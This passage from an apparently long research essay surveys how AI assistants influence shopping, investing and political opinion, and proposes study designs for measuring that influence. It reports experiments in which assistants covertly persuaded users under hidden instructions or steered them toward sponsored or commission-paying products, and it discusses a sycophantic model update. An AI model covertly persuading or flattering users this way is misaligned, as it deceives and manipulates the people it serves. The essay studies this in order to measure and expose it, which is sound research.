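Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on people who saw the argument because they were in that group (the complier effect) is therefore 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This is about twice the effect across the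 whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The remaining difference has several likely causes. The covert passages that named basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured opinion immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after the last covert mention, which inflates the gap because persuasion fades. The covert effect looked larger, at about 0.14, among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the topic in the day before the final survey, though these people may differ from the rest. People in the open conversation could also tell what the researchers were looking for, and some may have answered accordingly.

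Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced discussion, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later. The result suggests that secrecy limits persuasion less than the lack of an opening to raise the subject.

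Commercial advice is closer to that test than to the eight-week campaign, because somebody who asks which book or fund to buy has already raised the subject. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot with a hidden aim still raised sponsored choices by 14 points over a neutral listing. The political result therefore offers little reassurance about an assistant that recommends products, although it is good evidence that a company would struggle to change views on a subject its users seldom raise.

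Covert persuasion also has a downside for the company. People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Their actual use did not fall, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

### From the chat to the shop

The largest field evidence on sales comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). An international online retailer randomly divided 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. Two thirds got answers from a chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, or roughly 27 cents more per shopper.

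This comparison mostly measures the value of getting an answer instead of none, much as an outage does. Fang and colleagues could not read the conversations and say they cannot separate the effects of information and persuasion. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse, which suggests the chatbot did not persuade many people to buy things they regretted. A company could learn more by giving everyone a chatbot and randomly varying whether it recommends products or only answers questions.

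Outside such experiments, researchers have to follow people who choose to consult an assistant. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. They looked at answers that named a specific product at a shop the person had not visited in the past week. Within a day, 2.07 of every 100 such answers led to a visit to that product's page, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the shop, the named product was among them 44% of the time. When the researchers substituted another person's answer to a similar request, that share fell to 1.5%.

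The retailer would see little of the assistant's influence. After answers that recommended a shop or product, 89% of visits showed no sign of having come through a link from the assistant, and 54% followed a web search. The retailer's records would credit many of these sales to the search engine.

The pattern doesn't show whether the assistant changed anyone's choice. Suppose a woman needs a quiet kettle for under $50, and only one well-reviewed model fits. She asks an assistant, which names that kettle, and she opens its page. Without the assistant, she would have found the same kettle by searching the web. What she wants affects both the assistant's answer and the page she opens. Comparing her visits with those from earlier weeks doesn't solve this problem, because she didn't need a kettle then. Neither does comparing her with someone who got a different answer, because that person may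 have wanted a large kettle or a cheap one.

Iannelli and Ai tried to rule out some of this. They compared the hours after an answer with other times when the same person was equally active online, and visits did not rise at those other times. However, people can be equally active online without being equally interested in buying the product. People had also seldom looked at the named product in the previous week, which makes it less likely that they had already chosen it, though they may still have known what they needed. The data cover visits, not purchases. Iannelli and Ai propose that an assistant choose at random which of several suitable products to name, so that the shopper's needs do not determine which one it names.

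## Which research designs could measure a chatbot's influence on choices?

Randomly choosing which suitable product an assistant names would reveal a lot about its influence on choices, but only the company that runs the assistant can arrange this. Researchers who studied trading apps rarely had such help and relied on fixed rules, failures and launch dates. Chatbot studies could use all of these, along with chance differences in a chatbot's answers to the same question. Except for the studies named, the chatbot designs described here are proposals.

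### Why a conversation is harder to study than a notification

Anyone who knows Robinhood's 5% rule can work out which notification a customer received and why, but an assistant's answer depends on what the user wrote. A man who asks for a safe fund for his mother and a man who asks for a fund that could double his money will get different suggestions, but they would have bought different funds even without an assistant. Selection therefore happens within the conversation as well as in the decision to start one. It continues with each message, because someone already half convinced asks more questions and reads more arguments. Comparing people by how many arguments they read would therefore overstate the chatbot's persuasiveness.

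A broker can send the same notification to many users, but a chatbot may word every reply differently. To draw general conclusions, researchers have to group replies by some feature, such as whether they name a particular fund. Replies in the same group still differ in length, tone and the drawbacks they mention.

Software changes are also harder to interpret in chatbots than in trading apps. An app's developers can add one list without changing the rest of the screen, but replacing the model behind a chatbot may make its answers longer, warmer, better informed and more likely to name a brand, all at once.

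Finally, people often make the choice outside the chat. Iannelli and Ai found that half of the first visits to a shop after an answer naming a specific product came within 19 minutes, but most visits showed no link from the assistant. Advertisers can't match the AI company's record of the conversation to the shop's record of the purchase, because they receive only totals of views and clicks, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

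A broker with its own assistant can see both the conversations and the trades. Under the customer agreement for Cortex, Robinhood's AI assistant, the company logs every question and response. Cortex can also fill in an order for the customer to check and confirm. Brokerage assistants are therefore one of the best places to study a chatbot's influence, if brokers are willing to share their records.

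### Cut-offs

A cut-off is useful only if software applies it consistently, and the clearest case in a chatbot is advertising. ChatGPT sells ad space through a relevance-weighted second-price auction, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In such an auction, each bid is multiplied by the ad's relevance to the conversation, and the highest scorer wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one meal-kit company bids $2 with a relevance of 0.90 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.58. The first wins with a score of 1.80 to 1.74 and pays about $1.93. With a relevance of 0.86, it would have scored 1.72 and lost.

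Users should be about equally interested in meal kits whether the company narrowly won or narrowly lost the ad slot in their conversation. A difference in their later orders would then be the effect of its ad compared with the rival's. Advertisers can hardly control which side of the cutoff a single conversation falls on, so the main assumption, that the two groups are comparable, is plausible. But only OpenAI has the scores. The ads also appear below the answer, and OpenAI states that they do not influence its content, so this design would measure the effect of the ad and not of the chatbot's advice.

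OpenAI also withholds ads from people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Declared age is a poor cut-off because people lie about it and because turning 18 also lets them open a brokerage account or borrow money. A threshold in the predicted-age score would be better, unless that score also determines what kind of answers an account receives.

To measure the influence of a chatbot's advice, the most useful rules are those that limit which products it can look up. Suppose a shop's assistant searches only products with an average rating of at least 4.0 stars. Comparing products rated 3.9 and 4.0 would show how much being available to the assistant adds to sales. The likely problem is that the shop's website may also let customers filter at four stars, which could affect sales at the same cutoff. The $300 million line at Robinhood faced the same threat. Cortex, which lacks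 comprehensive data on some penny stocks, would also present this problem, because American rules generally treat shares priced below $5 as penny stocks and brokers handle them differently in other ways.

A rule that exists only as an instruction to the model, such as "recommend well-reviewed products", gives a much less sharp cut-off because the model may not always follow it.

Message limits provide the weakest version of this design. If a free plan allows 20 messages a day, a user who asks for a recommendation in their 20th message gets an answer, and one who asks in their 21st has to wait. But people who know the limit will ask their important questions first. ChatGPT users on the free plan can also turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages, so those who hit the lower limit have chosen it.

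### Lookups that fail

Many assistants look things up before they answer, such as products in a catalogue or details stored from the user's past conversations. If the lookup takes too long, the assistant can answer without it. These failed lookups resemble the notifications in Chen's study that never reached the phone. Comparing people whose lookup failed with people whose lookup worked avoids bias from who chooses to consult a chatbot, because both groups asked for advice.

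Comparing conversations where a chatbot's product search failed with those where it worked would show what current product information adds to its answers. If people buy the catalogue's products more often when the search works, the suggestions probably steered them. Failed memory lookups would similarly show whether personal information makes the advice more influential, which is hard to study otherwise without changing the chatbot.

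The most likely problem is that search time depends on the request. A search for "kettle" may take a second, while one for a quiet kettle under $50 that ships to Alaska may time out. People who write the longer request know what they want and may be closer to buying. Researchers could check for this by comparing what the two groups had written and browsed beforehand. A similar check on Chen's data found a difference in earlier clicks on watch-list stocks. Researchers could also use only faults that affect every kind of request, such as one server failing.

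People whose lookup fails may ask again, so the analysis should classify them by their first attempt, which gives an intention-to-treat effect. The delay also complicates the analysis, since some people will leave before the answer appears.

This is probably the best of the accidental designs, but only the company can see which lookups failed. A company willing to share those records could instead skip one lookup in a hundred at random, which would remove the main doubt.

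### Launches by country, plan and date

Advertising reached ChatGPT's users in stages. The dates below come from OpenAI's page and its announcements, *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The dates for Europe come from two press reports, Kitson's *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *Publicités dans ChatGPT*.

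| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Test begins in the United States, for adults on the Free and Go plans |
| 26 March | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand within weeks |
| By 11 August | Ads running in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 24 August | Launch in France, as part of an expansion to 31 European countries |
| 23 September | Launch begins in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Taiwan |
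| 21 October | 26 more countries, bringing the total to 89 |

A difference-in-differences study could compare September purchases in France with those in a country that got ads in October. ChatGPT's paid Plus and Pro plans carry no ads, so researchers could also subtract the change in purchases among those subscribers in each country. This would remove the effects of shocks that affect all of a country's ChatGPT users, such as a national holiday.

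Parallel trends is the assumption most likely to fail. OpenAI chooses where to launch, and advertisers may start television and search campaigns in the same weeks. Some users will also respond to ads by upgrading or opting out, so researchers would have to group people by their pre-launch plan. The launch date also doesn't mark full exposure. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in Europe could buy ads directly only from 31 August, and the number of ads probably grew after that. Ads run in 89 countries, so few large markets remain for comparison.

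Researchers could also use the launches to test, without purchase data, OpenAI's statement that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts in a country before and after ads arrive there, and count how often the answers name advertisers. They would need to ask the same questions from accounts in countries without ads to control for other changes to the model, and repeat each question many times because the answers vary.

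Robinhood's assistant, Cortex, offers a cleaner comparison for financial decisions. Robinhood (2025) first announced it on 27 March 2025, and on 16 December announced a new version that would run throughout the app. According to Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025), customers would be able to discuss trading ideas with the assistant and place orders from early 2026. The customer agreement carries the code 20260226, which suggests 26 February 2026, although customers may have got access on a different day. At launch the assistant was available only to iPhone users who subscribed to Robinhood Gold, the paid membership, and Robinhood still described it that way in August 2026.

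Suppose that, from the month before the launch to the month after, average trades rose from 10 to 13 among Gold customers with iPhones and from 8 to 9 among Gold customers with Android phones. The iPhone group's increase was larger by 2 trades. If iPhone owners without Gold also had a larger increase than Android owners without Gold, by half a trade, the estimated effect of offering Cortex is 1.5 trades. Researchers should group customers by their Gold membership before the December announcement, because some people may have joined to get the assistant.

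The 1.5 trades would measure more than persuasion, because Cortex also fills in orders, which makes trading easier, and can show customers news and their daily returns without being asked. It would be more informative to see whether the iPhone group began to buy different stocks, and whether Cortex had mentioned those stocks.

Researchers should not take launch dates from headlines. Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) appeared on 29 September, the same day Robinhood (2026) described its new built-in trading agents as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". An event study centred on that day would measure the effect of publicity. Customers had been able to connect outside AI agents to their accounts since 27 May, according to Roberts's *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (2026). More than 150,000 had opened accounts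 for outside agents by late September, but people who hand their trading to software in the first few months are hardly typical customers.

### When the model changes: GPT-4o in April 2025

A company sometimes replaces a chatbot's model for everybody within days, and occasionally reverses the change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it could also encourage impulsive actions. After complaints, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

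A chatbot update that is later reversed provides better evidence than one that stays in place. If some behaviour jumped on 25 April and fell back a few days later, a gradual trend could not explain it. But the 25 April update also changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, so a jump would not show that flattery was the cause.

The update's timing makes it hard to use for research on investing. It was fully in place only from a Friday to a Monday, which included two trading days, and share prices were already swinging after the American tariff announcements of early April. Word of the update also spread over the weekend, and many people opened ChatGPT to test whether it would praise nonsense, so the conversations of those days were unusual whatever the model wrote.

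A chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes cautious people towards caution and reckless people towards risk, so average risk-taking might not change even if individual choices do. Researchers would need to know which way each person was leaning before the chatbot answered, perhaps from their first message, and then check whether more people acted on that leaning.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) avoids these problems with an experiment. Each participant completed ten tasks. In some they decided alone, and in others they first talked for two and a half to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The two chatbots differed only in their instructions, so a difference in decisions would be the effect of the extra sycophancy. The experiment also randomly assigned GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 to run the conversation, which separates the effect of the model from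 that of the instructions.

OpenAI tested the April update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Comparing their later decisions with other users' would give much stronger evidence than the weekend after the release, if the company recorded decisions as well as ratings.

Comparing models is harder still when users pick their own. Robinhood plans to let customers choose which company's model runs their trading agent, and adventurous traders may prefer a different one from cautious traders. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an approach by Jin and Syrgkanis to this kind of problem. They estimate the models' effects by combining a small randomised experiment with an offline simulator, and use the much larger records of ordinary use to make the estimates more precise.

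### Products the chatbot did not mention

The study of the contracts-for-difference broker compared stocks named in notifications with stocks the notifications did not mention. A similar triple difference for chatbots would take the change in people's interest in products the answer named and subtract the change for products it left out. This should remove the effect of someone being in the mood to shop, which should raise visits to all products together.

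The effect estimated from Iannelli and Ai's figures depends heavily on the comparison. For every 100 answers that named a specific product, visits to that product's page rose by about two. Visits to other products at the same shop also rose, from 1.4 to between 2.6 and 3.5. Subtracting that increase leaves an effect of between zero and one visit per 100 answers.

Subtracting the extra visits to other products is right if people made them because they were in the mood to shop. But if the assistant's answer sent people to the shop and they then looked around, those visits are part of its effect and shouldn't be subtracted. The data can't distinguish these cases. Comparing the named product with one similar product, instead of the whole shop, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

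A more serious weakness is that the assistant picks the product to suit the request. If a shopper asks for a kettle, subtracting their interest in toasters doesn't remove their existing need for a kettle from the estimate. The contracts-for-difference broker may have predicted what its customers wanted, but a chatbot's users tell it directly. This design is therefore useful mainly as a check. A better comparison is a product that the assistant could equally well have named, but researchers would need to know what else it might have written.

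### Outages

An outage mainly shows how much people rely on access to a chatbot, not whether a different answer would have changed their choice. It could be more informative if a broker's assistant failed while the rest of the app kept working. The broker could compare customers who opened the assistant in the ten minutes before the failure with those who tried to open it in the ten minutes after. Both groups wanted help at nearly the same time, so they faced much the same market. The broker could also see which stocks each group bought, which public trade records don't show.

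This would fail if a surge of customers after some news caused the breakdown, because the later group would then contain more people reacting to the news.

### Chance in the model's own replies

A language model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, usually words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which proposes auditing chatbots' brand recommendations by asking the same question repeatedly, sets out how this works. The probability of token v is

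p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where z is the score, the sum runs over all possible tokens u, and τ is a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the likeliest token. Suppose a model is about to name a brand of headphones and, at a temperature of 1, would choose Larch 60% of the time and Finch 40%. At a temperature of 0.3, Larch's share rises to about 79%. Many systems then discard unlikely tokens and keep only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. With a threshold of 95%, Finch survives. With one of 75%, Larch alone is enough and everybody who reaches that point gets Larch.

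When a chatbot's replies are partly random, two people with the same needs can receive different recommendations by chance alone. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each such reply a micro experiment, an experiment on one person. To use the experiment, the company has to record a reply that the person could have received but didn't.

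Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to each of 1,000 people who ask about headphones, sends one at random and stores the other.

| The two drafts | People | Reply sent | Bought Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name Larch | 400 | Larch | 200 |
| One names each | 100 | Larch | 30 |
| One names each | 100 | Finch | 12 |
| Both name Finch | 400 | Finch | 8 |

Of the 500 people who received a Larch reply, 230 bought Larch (46%), compared with 20 of the 500 who received a Finch reply (4%). The gap of 42 percentage points is mostly selection, because the assistant names Larch to people whose requests suit it. Among the 200 people whose drafts differed, only chance decided which one they saw, and the gap is 30% − 12% = 18 points. In symbols, the effect is

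E(Y | V = 1, Vᴺ = 0) − E(Y | V = 0, Vᴺ = 1),

where Y is 1 if the person bought Larch, V is 1 if the reply they received named Larch, and Vᴺ is 1 if the unsent draft did. The people with matching drafts drop out because nothing varied for them.

With this design, researchers don't need to know why the assistant favoured Larch for some people. Both drafts answer the same message and draw on the same stored information, so anything the message reveals about the person affects both. Ordinary statistical adjustment, by contrast, can remove only differences that somebody has recorded.

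Athey and colleagues also cover systems that favour one of the candidates. They weight each person by the inverse of the probability of the reply that person received. This is correct when software picks from a fixed shortlist with unequal chances, but it would be a mistake for pairs of drafts that the model wrote independently. If the model names Larch 80% of the time and Finch 20% for some people, the chance of Larch first and Finch second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, and the reverse order is equally likely. The two groups are therefore already balanced among people whose drafts differ. Weighting would count the Finch group four times as heavily as the Larch group and could show an effect where none exists.

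A company that didn't store a second draft could produce one later by running the model again with the same model version, instructions, stored information and temperature. Athey and colleagues suggest a way to test whether the reruns match the live system. Among people for whom the reruns name Larch 30% of the time, about 30% should have originally received a Larch reply. If 45% did, the reruns don't match. Reruns are easier with chatbots than with a shop's recommendation software, because AI companies keep many older versions of their models available, while the shop's software may change every day.

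This assumption is the most likely to fail, especially for researchers outside the company. Two people who type identical questions into ChatGPT may get different answers because of their past conversations, their country or a test the company is running, and outsiders can't tell those differences from chance. They would have to build their own assistant on a model they can control.

The estimate also covers only people whose requests left the recommendation open, so it provides little information about those for whom the assistant always names Larch. It works best for the first reply that names a product, because a second draft written further into the conversation would answer a user message that the first recommendation had already shaped. Even so, among the designs that need no deliberate experiment, this one comes closest to measuring how much an answer changes a choice.

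### Which part of the reply made the difference?

The 18 points are the effect of the Larch replies as the model writes them, and those replies might also be more enthusiastic than the Finch replies or more likely to quote a price. In Iannelli and Ai's data, answers that quoted a price near the shop's name were followed by about one more visit to the named product per 100 answers than answers that didn't. A company deciding whether to recommend Larch more often needs the combined effect, while a regulator deciding whether to restrict flattering language needs the effect of the flattery alone.

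Changing one feature of a text can change others, which complicates experiments that use text as the treatment. For example, a model asked to rewrite a reply in a friendlier tone may also make it longer and mention fewer drawbacks. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple comparisons of such texts give significantly biased estimates. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to strengthen chosen features as the model writes. They then adjust statistically for the other content that changed.

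To study one feature of a chatbot's replies, such as flattery, while holding the rest of the text constant, researchers often have a language model summarise each reply as a list of numbers and then compare replies with similar numbers. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) warns that the numbers can also record the feature under study. If every flattering reply gets numbers unlike those of any plain reply, no flattering reply can be matched with a plain one.

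*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes having a model write the texts, so that researchers can use the internal numbers from which the model produced each one. Its example is political candidates' biographies with and without military service. Researchers could do the same with fund recommendations that do or don't mention fees. The method needs a model whose internal workings are open to inspection, which rules out the models behind ChatGPT. Someone may also have to read the texts to check that the model followed its instructions. These methods suit laboratory experiments better than the records of a commercial chatbot, but researchers could use them to explain why a reply that names a product has the effect it does.

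### Experiments by companies and by outsiders

Companies run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes chatbot engineers as constantly running some version of a randomised trial, so the best evidence may already exist inside the companies. OpenAI's February advertising test went to "a subset" of eligible American users, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI begins ad testing in the US* (2026). If OpenAI picked that subset at random, it can measure how the ads affected people's behaviour. The results it published in March covered trust, how often people dismissed ads and how relevant the ads were, but not whether the ads changed what people bought.

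Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random in their bookshop experiment, which makes it a good template for a company test. They also randomly assigned one of five AI models to each conversation and found no significant differences between the models. This suggests that a chatbot's instructions can matter more than the underlying model, so a company test should vary the instructions and hold the model constant.

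An A/B test can still give a misleading result if one group's treatment affects the other. Suppose an assistant recommends a small hotel to half its users and the hotel fills up. Users in the other half who wanted a room can't get one, so the recommendation appears to have more influence than it did. The more common problem is probably that the company chooses what to measure and publish.

Outsiders can instead randomise invitations. Suppose a pension provider emails 5,000 randomly chosen members, inviting them to ask its new assistant about their funds, and sends nothing to another 5,000. In the invited group, 30% use the assistant and 8% change funds, compared with 10% and 6% in the other group. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 percentage points. Because the invitation raises use of the assistant by 20 points, the effect on compliers, who use it only if invited, is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points.

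The 10-point estimate would be too high if the email also reminded people that they had a pension. Researchers could largely solve this by sending the other group an email about their funds that doesn't mention the assistant. Paying for subscriptions creates a similar problem. If researchers gave randomly chosen investors a Robinhood Gold membership, its other benefits might make them trade more.

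Researchers can use invitations, like outages, to measure the effect of access. To measure steering as well, they could run their own assistant, invite people to use it and randomise its instructions, as the eight-week study of covert political persuasion did. The obstacle is getting enough people to use it for decisions they would have made anyway.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it would measure | Assumption most likely to fail | Verdict for chatbots |
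|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | Effect of an ad, or of being available to the assistant | Nothing else changes at the same line | Good for ads and product listings, poor for message limits |
| Failed lookups | Effect of product data or stored personal information on choices | Failures are unrelated to the request | Promising, but needs company records |
| Staged launches | Effect of offering a feature | Parallel trends between countries, plans or phones | Fair, and best at a broker that also sees the trades |
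| Model switches | Combined effect of everything that changed | Nothing else happened in those days | Weak for explaining causes; GPT-4o's weekend is a poor case for investing |
| Triple differences with unmentioned products | Extra interest in the named product | The user's need was not specific to that product | Useful only as a check |
| Outages | Effect of access | The failure is unrelated to demand | Good for reliance, poor for persuasion |
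| Chance in replies | Effect of one recommendation instead of another | The stored or rerun draft comes from the same system | Strongest design without a deliberate experiment |
| Company A/B tests | Effect of whatever the company varies | One group's treatment does not affect the other | Best of all, if the company measures choices and publishes |
| Randomised invitations | Effect of using an assistant, for those who accept | The invitation has no influence of its own | Best option for outsiders studying access |

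## How would such a study be run, and how large must it be?

Failed lookups make a good worked example because they happen anyway and the company can log them. Suppose the broker Plum has an assistant in its trading app that answers a customer's question by searching Plum's catalogue and suggesting three funds. In 7% of sessions, the failure rate Chen found for notifications, the search times out and the assistant gives a general answer that names no fund. The researchers want to know whether suggesting funds makes customers more likely to buy one of them within a day.

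### Saving the message first

Plum's software should save each user message, with the time and the customer's holdings, before the search begins. The researchers should describe sessions using only that record, because anything later may be a result of the failure. For example, a customer who gets no suggestions may send three more messages, and comparing only sessions of equal length would then match a frustrated customer with a curious one. Chen's analysis may have a similar problem, because it adjusts for how long each person was online that day, and a notification could have lengthened that time.

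The researchers also need the saved message to define the outcome, because in a failed session the assistant suggested no funds whose purchases they could count. They can later rerun the search on the saved message and the catalogue from the day of the session to find the three funds it would have returned. They should do the same for the sessions that worked, and count purchases from the rerun list in both groups. Otherwise, any mismatch between the live search and the rerun could look like an effect of the suggestions.

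### Were the failures chance?

The comparison is fair only if failures are unrelated to who is asking, when, and about what. The hour is the likeliest problem, because servers struggle when many customers log in at the market's opening. In this example, the suggestions have no effect at all:

| | Sessions | Searches that fail | Customers who buy a listed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour of trading | 18,000 | 12% | 20% |
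| Rest of the day | 90,000 | 6% | 8% |

About 7% of searches fail, and 2,160 of the 7,560 failures happen in the first hour, when customers are most likely to buy. As a result, even if the suggestions had no effect, 11.4% of customers whose search failed would buy a listed fund, compared with 9.9% of the others. The suggestions would seem to reduce purchases by 1.5 points, and a true increase of 1 point would look like a fall of half a point. Comparing failed and working sessions within the same hour removes this error.

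The topic needs the same treatment, because searches for specific requests may take longer. Plum's researchers could compare sessions on the same topic. For regular users, they could also compare the same person's failed and working sessions, much as Chen allowed for each person's usual level of clicking.

To check what remains, they can use the saved records to predict each customer's chance of buying, then compare the average prediction in the two groups. With this many sessions, even a harmless gap may be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. A gap of 0.05 points would hardly affect an estimate of 1 point, but a gap of 0.6 would make it unreliable. The check can't detect differences that Plum never recorded.

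### Purchases and the placebo

Suppose the failures pass these checks, and 10,044 of the 100,440 customers whose search worked (10%) bought a fund on their list, compared with 680 of the 7,560 whose search failed (9%). The intention-to-treat effect would be 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. If 14% of each group bought a fund of some kind, the suggestions would have changed which funds people bought without increasing the share of customers who bought one.

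The placebo test repeats the comparison for funds that never appeared in anyone's search results during the study. If customers who saw suggestions also bought more of these funds, by say 0.8 points, they were probably already more inclined to buy, and most of the 1-point effect may not be due to the suggestions.

A fall in purchases of never-suggested funds is harder to interpret. In this example, the extra buyers of suggested funds would otherwise have bought something else, so these purchases could be up to 1 point lower even if the design is sound. The researchers therefore need a second placebo that the suggestions cannot have affected, such as purchases of the listed funds on the day before the session.

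### How many sessions?

The estimate is a difference between two purchase rates, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ (N × q(1 − q))). Here N is the number of sessions, p the purchase rate and q the share of searches that fail. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it by bad luck. An effect 0.84 standard errors larger would be missed only one time in five. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

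N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (d² × q(1 − q)).

With p = 10%, d = 1 percentage point and q = 7%, the study needs 7.84 × 0.09 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.0651), or about 108,000 sessions. If Plum deliberately withheld suggestions in half of all sessions, about 28,000 would be enough. The table shows the number of sessions needed for other effects and shares, all at a purchase rate of 10%.

| Share of sessions without suggestions | Effect of 2 points | Effect of 1 point | Effect of 0.5 points |
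|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 178,000 | 713,000 | 2.9 million |
| 7% | 27,000 | 108,000 | 434,000 |
| 50% | 7,000 | 28,000 | 113,000 |

Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Suggestions failed in only about 7,600 of the 108,000 sessions, and adding unlimited working sessions would reduce the standard error only from 0.36 to 0.34 points. The deliberate experiment needs far fewer sessions, but it leaves 14,000 customers without suggestions, almost twice as many as the accidental one.

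A purchase rate of 10% is optimistic. In Iannelli and Ai's shopping data, only about 2% of answers that named a product led to even a visit to its page within a day. If the suggestions raised the share of Plum's customers who bought a listed fund from 1% to 1.1%, the study would need about 1.2 million sessions.

Many customers won't read the suggestions. If only 40% do, an intention-to-treat effect of 1 point means an effect of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points for those who read them (the complier effect). Plum would overestimate this effect if it compared readers with the failed group. Suppose 16% of readers and 6% of non-readers buy, which gives the overall 10%. The gap between readers and the failed group is then 16 − 9 = 7 points, but 4.5 of those points arise because people who read suggestions were more likely to buy anyway.

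If only 20% read the suggestions and the effect on each reader is the same, the intention-to-treat effect falls to half a point and the study has to be four times as large.

### Customers who come back

The formula treats every session as coming from a different person. This matters little if faults occur independently in each session, so that the same customer sometimes gets suggestions and sometimes doesn't. It matters much more if faults keep affecting the same customers, perhaps because Plum handles each account on a fixed server and one server is faulty. The required number of sessions is then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per customer and ρ is the correlation in purchasing between sessions from the same customer. With six sessions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, and the study needs about 270,000 sessions.

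Repeated sessions also mix up the groups. Counting each customer by the first attempt handles people who retry right after a failed search, but suggestions can also have an effect days later. If a customer saw a fund suggested on Monday and bought it on Wednesday, just after a failed search, the purchase would count as one made without suggestions.

The simplest solution is to use only each customer's first session, which requires 108,000 customers. A large broker could find that many in weeks, but a small one might never do so.

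### Advice or steering?

A 1-point rise in purchases would be good for customers if the funds suited them and bad if Plum had picked the funds for its commission. To tell these apart, Plum needs a third group that gets neutral suggestions, for example suitable funds in random order. Suppose that 3% of customers without suggestions buy a fund that pays Plum a commission, compared with 4% of those who get neutral suggestions and 9% of those who get Plum's own ranking. Suggestions alone then add 1 point, and Plum's ranking adds another 5. Detecting that 5-point difference would take fewer than 800 sessions, split evenly between the neutral list and Plum's ranking.

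Fees show whether the steering was harmful, at least when the funds track the same index. If the commission funds charge 0.5 percentage points a year more than equivalent funds, a customer who invests $2,000 pays an extra $10 a year. If the ranking moves 5 of every 100 customers into those funds, the 100 customers together pay an extra $50 a year. The researchers should average fees over every customer in each group, counting zero for those who bought nothing, since average fees among buyers alone could rise simply because the ranking attracted different buyers. Fees are a less useful measure when the funds hold different investments, because a more expensive fund may be the better choice for someone who needs its lower risk.

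Plum could also tell customers about the commission afterwards and let them switch for free, much as Salvi and colleagues let readers reconsider their books. The announcement alone puts some people off, so the group with neutral suggestions needs an equivalent one. In the book experiment, the share who kept their book fell about 2 points more after persuasion than after a neutral chat, so the persuasion itself can explain no more than about 2 points of the drop. Salvi and colleagues also had to find the right payment, because nearly everyone in a pilot took the money when offered $2 instead of $1, which would have hidden any difference between the groups.

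Regret is the weakest of these measures. Customers tend to regret buying a fund that has fallen, however good the advice was, so regret rates are of little use unless they are compared between groups in the same weeks. Early sales are a poor substitute for a survey, because investors tend to sell funds that have gained (the disposition effect). Surveying only buyers also shrinks the sample. Only 680 buyers in the study above had a failed search, so if 20% of buyers regret their purchase and every buyer answers the survey, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

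### Who has the records?

Plum does, and it could run this study tomorrow. Outsiders would need its cooperation or another source of data.

An opt-in panel, such as the one Iannelli and Ai used, covers several assistants at once, which no single company's logs do. But a panel can't show why an answer lacked a suggestion, and theirs didn't record purchases. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the company Scrunch AI, withheld the panel's size as commercially sensitive. The margin of error on their main estimate suggests roughly 6,000 answers, or more if some people contributed several, which is still far fewer than 108,000.

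Researchers can also ask people to download and donate their chat histories. These contain full conversations, so they can show how often an assistant names a fund and which funds it names most often. The histories don't record failed searches or unsent drafts, and donors can delete embarrassing chats first. If each donor had two conversations about funds, 108,000 sessions would require 54,000 donors, who would also have to hand over their brokerage statements.

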